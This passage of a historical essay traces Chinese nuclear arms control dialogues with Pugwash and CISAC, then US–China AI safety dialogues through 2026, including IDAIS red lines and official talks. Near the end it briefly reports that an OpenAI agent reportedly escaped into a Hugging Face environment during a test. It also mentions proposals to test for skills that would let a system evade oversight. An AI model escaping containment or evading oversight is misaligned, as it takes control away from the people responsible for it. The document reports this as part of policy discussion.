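Such remarks depended on privacy. The Chinese asked Panofsky what other channels the Americans had to the Soviets, and he named Pugwash among them. He said those groups also tried to influence public opinion, while CISAC's talks "must not influence public opinion". CISAC issued no joint statements or public reports, but both governments could learn what was said. At Campinas, Zhou had been speaking partly to the wider world, so he had every reason to keep to the official text. Hu, speaking privately, could explain a technical objection without committing China to anything.

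The same people sometimes attended both kinds of meeting. ISODARCO's *List of Participants*, an undated record from the Italian Pugwash group's disarmament school, includes Hu, Du Xiangwan (another CSGAC leader), CPAPD staff, and the American physicist Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member.

### What the talks achieved

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, in 1996. Panofsky and Garwin both thought the talks had helped. China had insisted on a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which are those for civilian purposes such as excavation. CISAC used American and Soviet failures to argue that such explosions were not worth the cost, and Panofsky believed this probably helped persuade Beijing to drop its objection and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The argument is more relevant to the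 test ban, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid peaceful explosions by states that already have nuclear weapons.

The physicist He Zuoxiu, who had worked on the bombs, defended peaceful nuclear explosions against Panofsky but later changed his mind. He insisted that his reason was the radioactive pollution they would cause and that Panofsky's arguments had nothing to do with it, though people do not always know or admit who persuaded them. His opinion is also not the government's, and the files that would show why the government changed its position are closed. Wang concludes only that an influence on policy is possible.

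China's test record complicates the claim about the test ban. In 1986 Zhu and his colleagues persuaded the government to speed up underground testing before a ban could take effect, and they did so again in 1992, when the United States proposed a comprehensive ban. China used the tests to perfect a neutron bomb and to make new warheads small enough to deploy. The last test took place on 29 July 1996, and within hours China announced that it would stop testing. China therefore signed the ban later that year after finishing its own tests, which is what Zhu had faulted the superpowers for in 1963.

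CISAC cannot have influenced the first acceleration, which came two years before the talks. The American proposal that prompted the second was public knowledge. But the talks clearly did not turn the weapons scientists against testing. They may have made it easier for China to sign the treaty, because the specialists who understood it had also made sure that the weapons programme could continue under it. I hesitate to credit the talks with more than that.

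The training of specialists is easier to establish. In September 1990 Zhu held a meeting at the defence science commission to enlarge its arms control staff. He also helped to make arms control physics a branch of applied physics in China, with its own students. In 2008 the two committees published a nuclear security glossary in English and Chinese. The glossary was a modest product, but without agreed translations delegations can misunderstand each other.

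### The interruptions of 1989 and 1999

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and the National Academy of Sciences suspended its exchanges with China. A CISAC meeting planned for the United States in 1989 or 1990 apparently did not take place. The talks resumed in October 1991 in Irvine, California, where Zhu led the Chinese delegation on his first visit to the United States since 1950. He told the meeting that the military significance of nuclear weapons "has been exaggerated".

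In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began working together directly, including on a joint demonstration of ways to guard and account for nuclear material. Garwin gave the CISAC talks some credit for this, because they had first brought the laboratories' experts together. The laboratory programme ended in 1999, after a congressional inquiry accused China in the Cox Report of stealing American nuclear secrets. The CISAC talks continued. They were probably easier to defend, because the laboratories had supplied sensors, computers and software, while the committees only talked. In 2017 China still wanted an American apology for the report before it would cooperate more broadly on nuclear arms control.

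### Both channels up to 2026

Chinese participation in Pugwash has continued for more than thirty years since Zhou's death. Pugwash records workshops in Beijing in 2004, 2006 and 2009, and an arms control meeting in Shanghai in December 2019, organised with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Chinese members of its Council have had official backgrounds. Pugwash's *Chen Huaifan* (2013) profiles a deputy secretary-general of CPAPD, and Pugwash's *Pan Zhenqiang* (2013) profiles a retired major general, who also appears in a 1988 photograph with Panofsky, Lee and Zhu.

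The current Chinese member of the Pugwash Council is Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua University. The bylaws quoted by Pugwash still specify that Council members represent no government. Tsinghua's CISS states in *LI Bin* that he once directed the arms control division of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, the weapons design institute from which Hu and Du came to the CISAC talks. Li thus comes from the field that Zhu set up to serve the weapons programme.

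CPAPD remains the official host. Karen Hallberg, the secretary-general of Pugwash, met Li and CPAPD officials in Beijing in June 2025, according to Pugwash's *Secretary General visits Hiroshima and Beijing* (2025). She returned in September for a CPAPD peace conference. Forty years after its founding, the non-governmental association was still headed by a senior state figure. Pugwash's *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* (2025) identifies its president, Peng Qinghua, as a vice chairman of the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

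China was less visible at the sixty-third conference, which followed in Hiroshima that November and drew about 190 participants from some 40 countries and regions (The Japan Times, 2025). The programme (Pugwash, 2025) lists plenary speakers from Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel but none from an institution in China. Tong Zhao, who spoke on nuclear reductions and on north-east Asia, represented the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. The programme does not list everyone who came, so Chinese scientists may well have been in the working groups. Contact certainly continued, as Pugwash's latest news includes a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk and "disruptive technologies".

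The private talks between CISAC and CSGAC are harder to follow. Wang traces them up to about 2018, their thirtieth year. There is no clear public evidence of whether the two groups still meet in 2026. They have never publicised their meetings, so the lack of evidence gives little reason to think they have stopped.

Other unofficial talks now address some of the same issues. CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation that promotes US–China exchange, supported a third "Strategic Security and Stability Dialogue" in Beijing. The American side included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Rose Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state for arms control. The participants saw openings in 2026 for work on topics such as nuclear energy, non-proliferation and nuclear terrorism, but the examples did not include limits on the two countries' own arsenals. According to the American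 Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026), China has about 600 warheads, is on the way to 1,000 by 2030, and has no arms control agreement with the United States.

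## US–China scientific dialogue on AI today

Since October 2023, Chinese and Western computer scientists have met once or twice a year at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The series is the main unofficial channel on the subject. Official talks between the American and Chinese governments began in May 2024, lapsed, and resumed in September 2026.

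### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, organised the meeting with a Berkeley research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. The conveners wanted to reach a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

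Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the first dialogue, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum started as a project inside FAR.AI and has since become an independent non-profit, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Some of its money comes from the Packard Foundation, an American charity, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

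After the first meeting, in Oxford, the group met in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. Participants sign a statement at each meeting. In Beijing they proposed "red lines", meaning kinds of AI system that nobody should develop. These included systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, asked states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and encourage research into independent ways of verifying safety claims. It also proposed a "Safety Assurance Framework", under which a developer would have to demonstrate to its own country's authorities that its systems did not cross the red lines. States could enforce common standards by closing their markets to developers that broke them.

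The Shanghai meeting focused on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The London meeting, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill could have some of the cyberattack methods that only states have now, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Governments probably find misuse easier to discuss with a rival than misalignment, because criminals and terrorists threaten both countries and neither has to admit that its own models are unsafe.

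FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the signatories of some of the statements. Yao signed those from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Toronto, signed the Beijing and Venice statements and later took part in Shanghai. The American share is small for a channel between the two leading AI powers. Hinton and Bengio work in Canada, and Russell is the only one of the four conveners at an American institution.

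### Chinese institutions and other unofficial talks

Tsinghua, a state university, is central to the Chinese side. Both Chinese conveners of IDAIS have posts there, and Yao also heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has run a Track II dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, described the dialogue's history at a public event held by Brookings (2025). CISS's founding chair was Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, so people with government experience have been prominent on both sides.

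The China AI Safety and Development Association is the closest Chinese equivalent to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up. Its founders presented it at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua and a research academy under China's industry ministry, and has no large laboratory of its own. Foreign scientists who seek contact with it therefore mostly meet people from universities and institutes they already know.

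Singapore organised a scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and researchers from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and the technology company Huawei were among the contributors to the resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on AI in China, also convenes Track II dialogues, according to his biography in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

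In an article on cooperation with the United States, Tsinghua CISS describes unofficial contact as a way to build an expert consensus that can later support official talks. It lists loss of control over advanced AI as a shared risk, along with biosecurity and terrorism. Chinese opinion in general is less receptive. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China find the Western fear of uncontrollable AI remote, expect the state to stop any dangerous system, and distrust American appeals for cooperation.

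### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. No second round followed. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute this partly to a mismatch between political and technical representatives. They advise both governments to send senior officials together with technical experts.

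Two months after Geneva, China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments have not met on the subject since November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi was evidently willing to state a principle about AI and nuclear weapons while his officials refused to discuss the weapons themselves. The principle required no inspections and no change to either arsenal.

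The governments held no AI talks in 2025. In May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that the two sides would start a dialogue. The Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and science officials had handled the subject in 2024. An analysis from Fudan University, written before the September session, attributes the change to the trade teams' frequent meetings and stable relationship, and predicts that the talks will drift towards trade questions such as export controls.

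Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. Neither government has yet said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

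During a recent test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the people who contained it used an open-source Chinese model to help. Tsinghua CISS cites the accident as a reason to continue the US–China dialogue, although it warns that rivalry could overshadow it.

The next round was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session on AI that month.

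Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave a firmer account the next day, saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such a commitment would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but this is one American official's description of a conversation. In Shenzhen, Xi himself called for the two countries to keep the technology under human control, which commits China to less than Bessent described.

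Nuclear talks may also restart. On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no steps towards limiting their arsenals. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi left out China's old condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The omission could be important, but one statement does not establish a change of policy.

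### Pugwash as a model for AI

*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay on the Venice statement in the magazine Noema, likens IDAIS to the Pugwash Conferences. In both cases, a few eminent scientists from rival countries met without waiting for their governments and tried to agree on an account of the danger that governments could work from. There are also several reasons to doubt that the Pugwash model fits.

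Companies build the leading AI systems, whereas the physicists at the early Pugwash meetings included people who had helped to make the bomb or who advised the governments that owned it. The four conveners of IDAIS are academics and cannot commit OpenAI or its Chinese competitors to anything. The Venice proposals partly address this problem because they are directed at states, which can require companies to prove that their systems are safe, but only if governments are willing to regulate. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Exchanges like the one in Singapore, where Huawei took part, involve companies directly, but a company engineer has an employer's interests to protect as well as a country's.

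Unlike hydrogen bombs, AI is also a commercial product, so a discussion of a model's safety can easily turn into one about who may buy chips or use the model. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the official talks to an exchange of technical practice on dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina also wants a narrow agenda of high-risk issues, but because she fears that Washington will use AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. She adds that China would not accept a passive role in a system of risk assessment designed by the United States. A narrow agenda would suit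 both sides, but it would exclude American restrictions on AI technology, the subject China has the most to complain about.

Technical discussion might help a rival build better systems. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tries to reduce this risk in *Topics for Track IIs* by choosing safety topics that add little to a system's abilities. Its examples include methods that discourage AI systems from seeking influence, ways of detecting abnormal behaviour, and tests for skills that would help a system evade human oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with extreme-risk tests, which are immature in both countries. The two sides could compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave.

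Neither proposal fully removes the problem. A detailed account of how a laboratory tests its model is likely to reveal some of what the model can do, and the weaknesses a red team finds are useful to an attacker. Both governments know that talks yield information. Former American officials interviewed in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, recommended the dialogue partly because it would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read that recommendation.

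It is also hard to tell how freely the Chinese participants speak. Most of them work for state universities or institutes, as their predecessors in the nuclear talks did. Yao has publicly signed far-reaching proposals, including the Beijing red lines. But Xi also calls for human control of AI, so a Chinese scientist can sign a statement supporting it without departing from official policy. A better test would be whether they would sign a statement criticising something the Chinese government or a leading Chinese company was doing.

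*International AI Safety Dialogues*, written by the think tank IAPS before the first global AI safety summit in 2023, advises organisers to avoid bias for or against either country, seek non-partisan funding, and encourage truth-seeking over negotiation. This could make participants more comfortable admitting uncertainty or discussing technical failures, but it would not change what their employers expect to hear afterwards.
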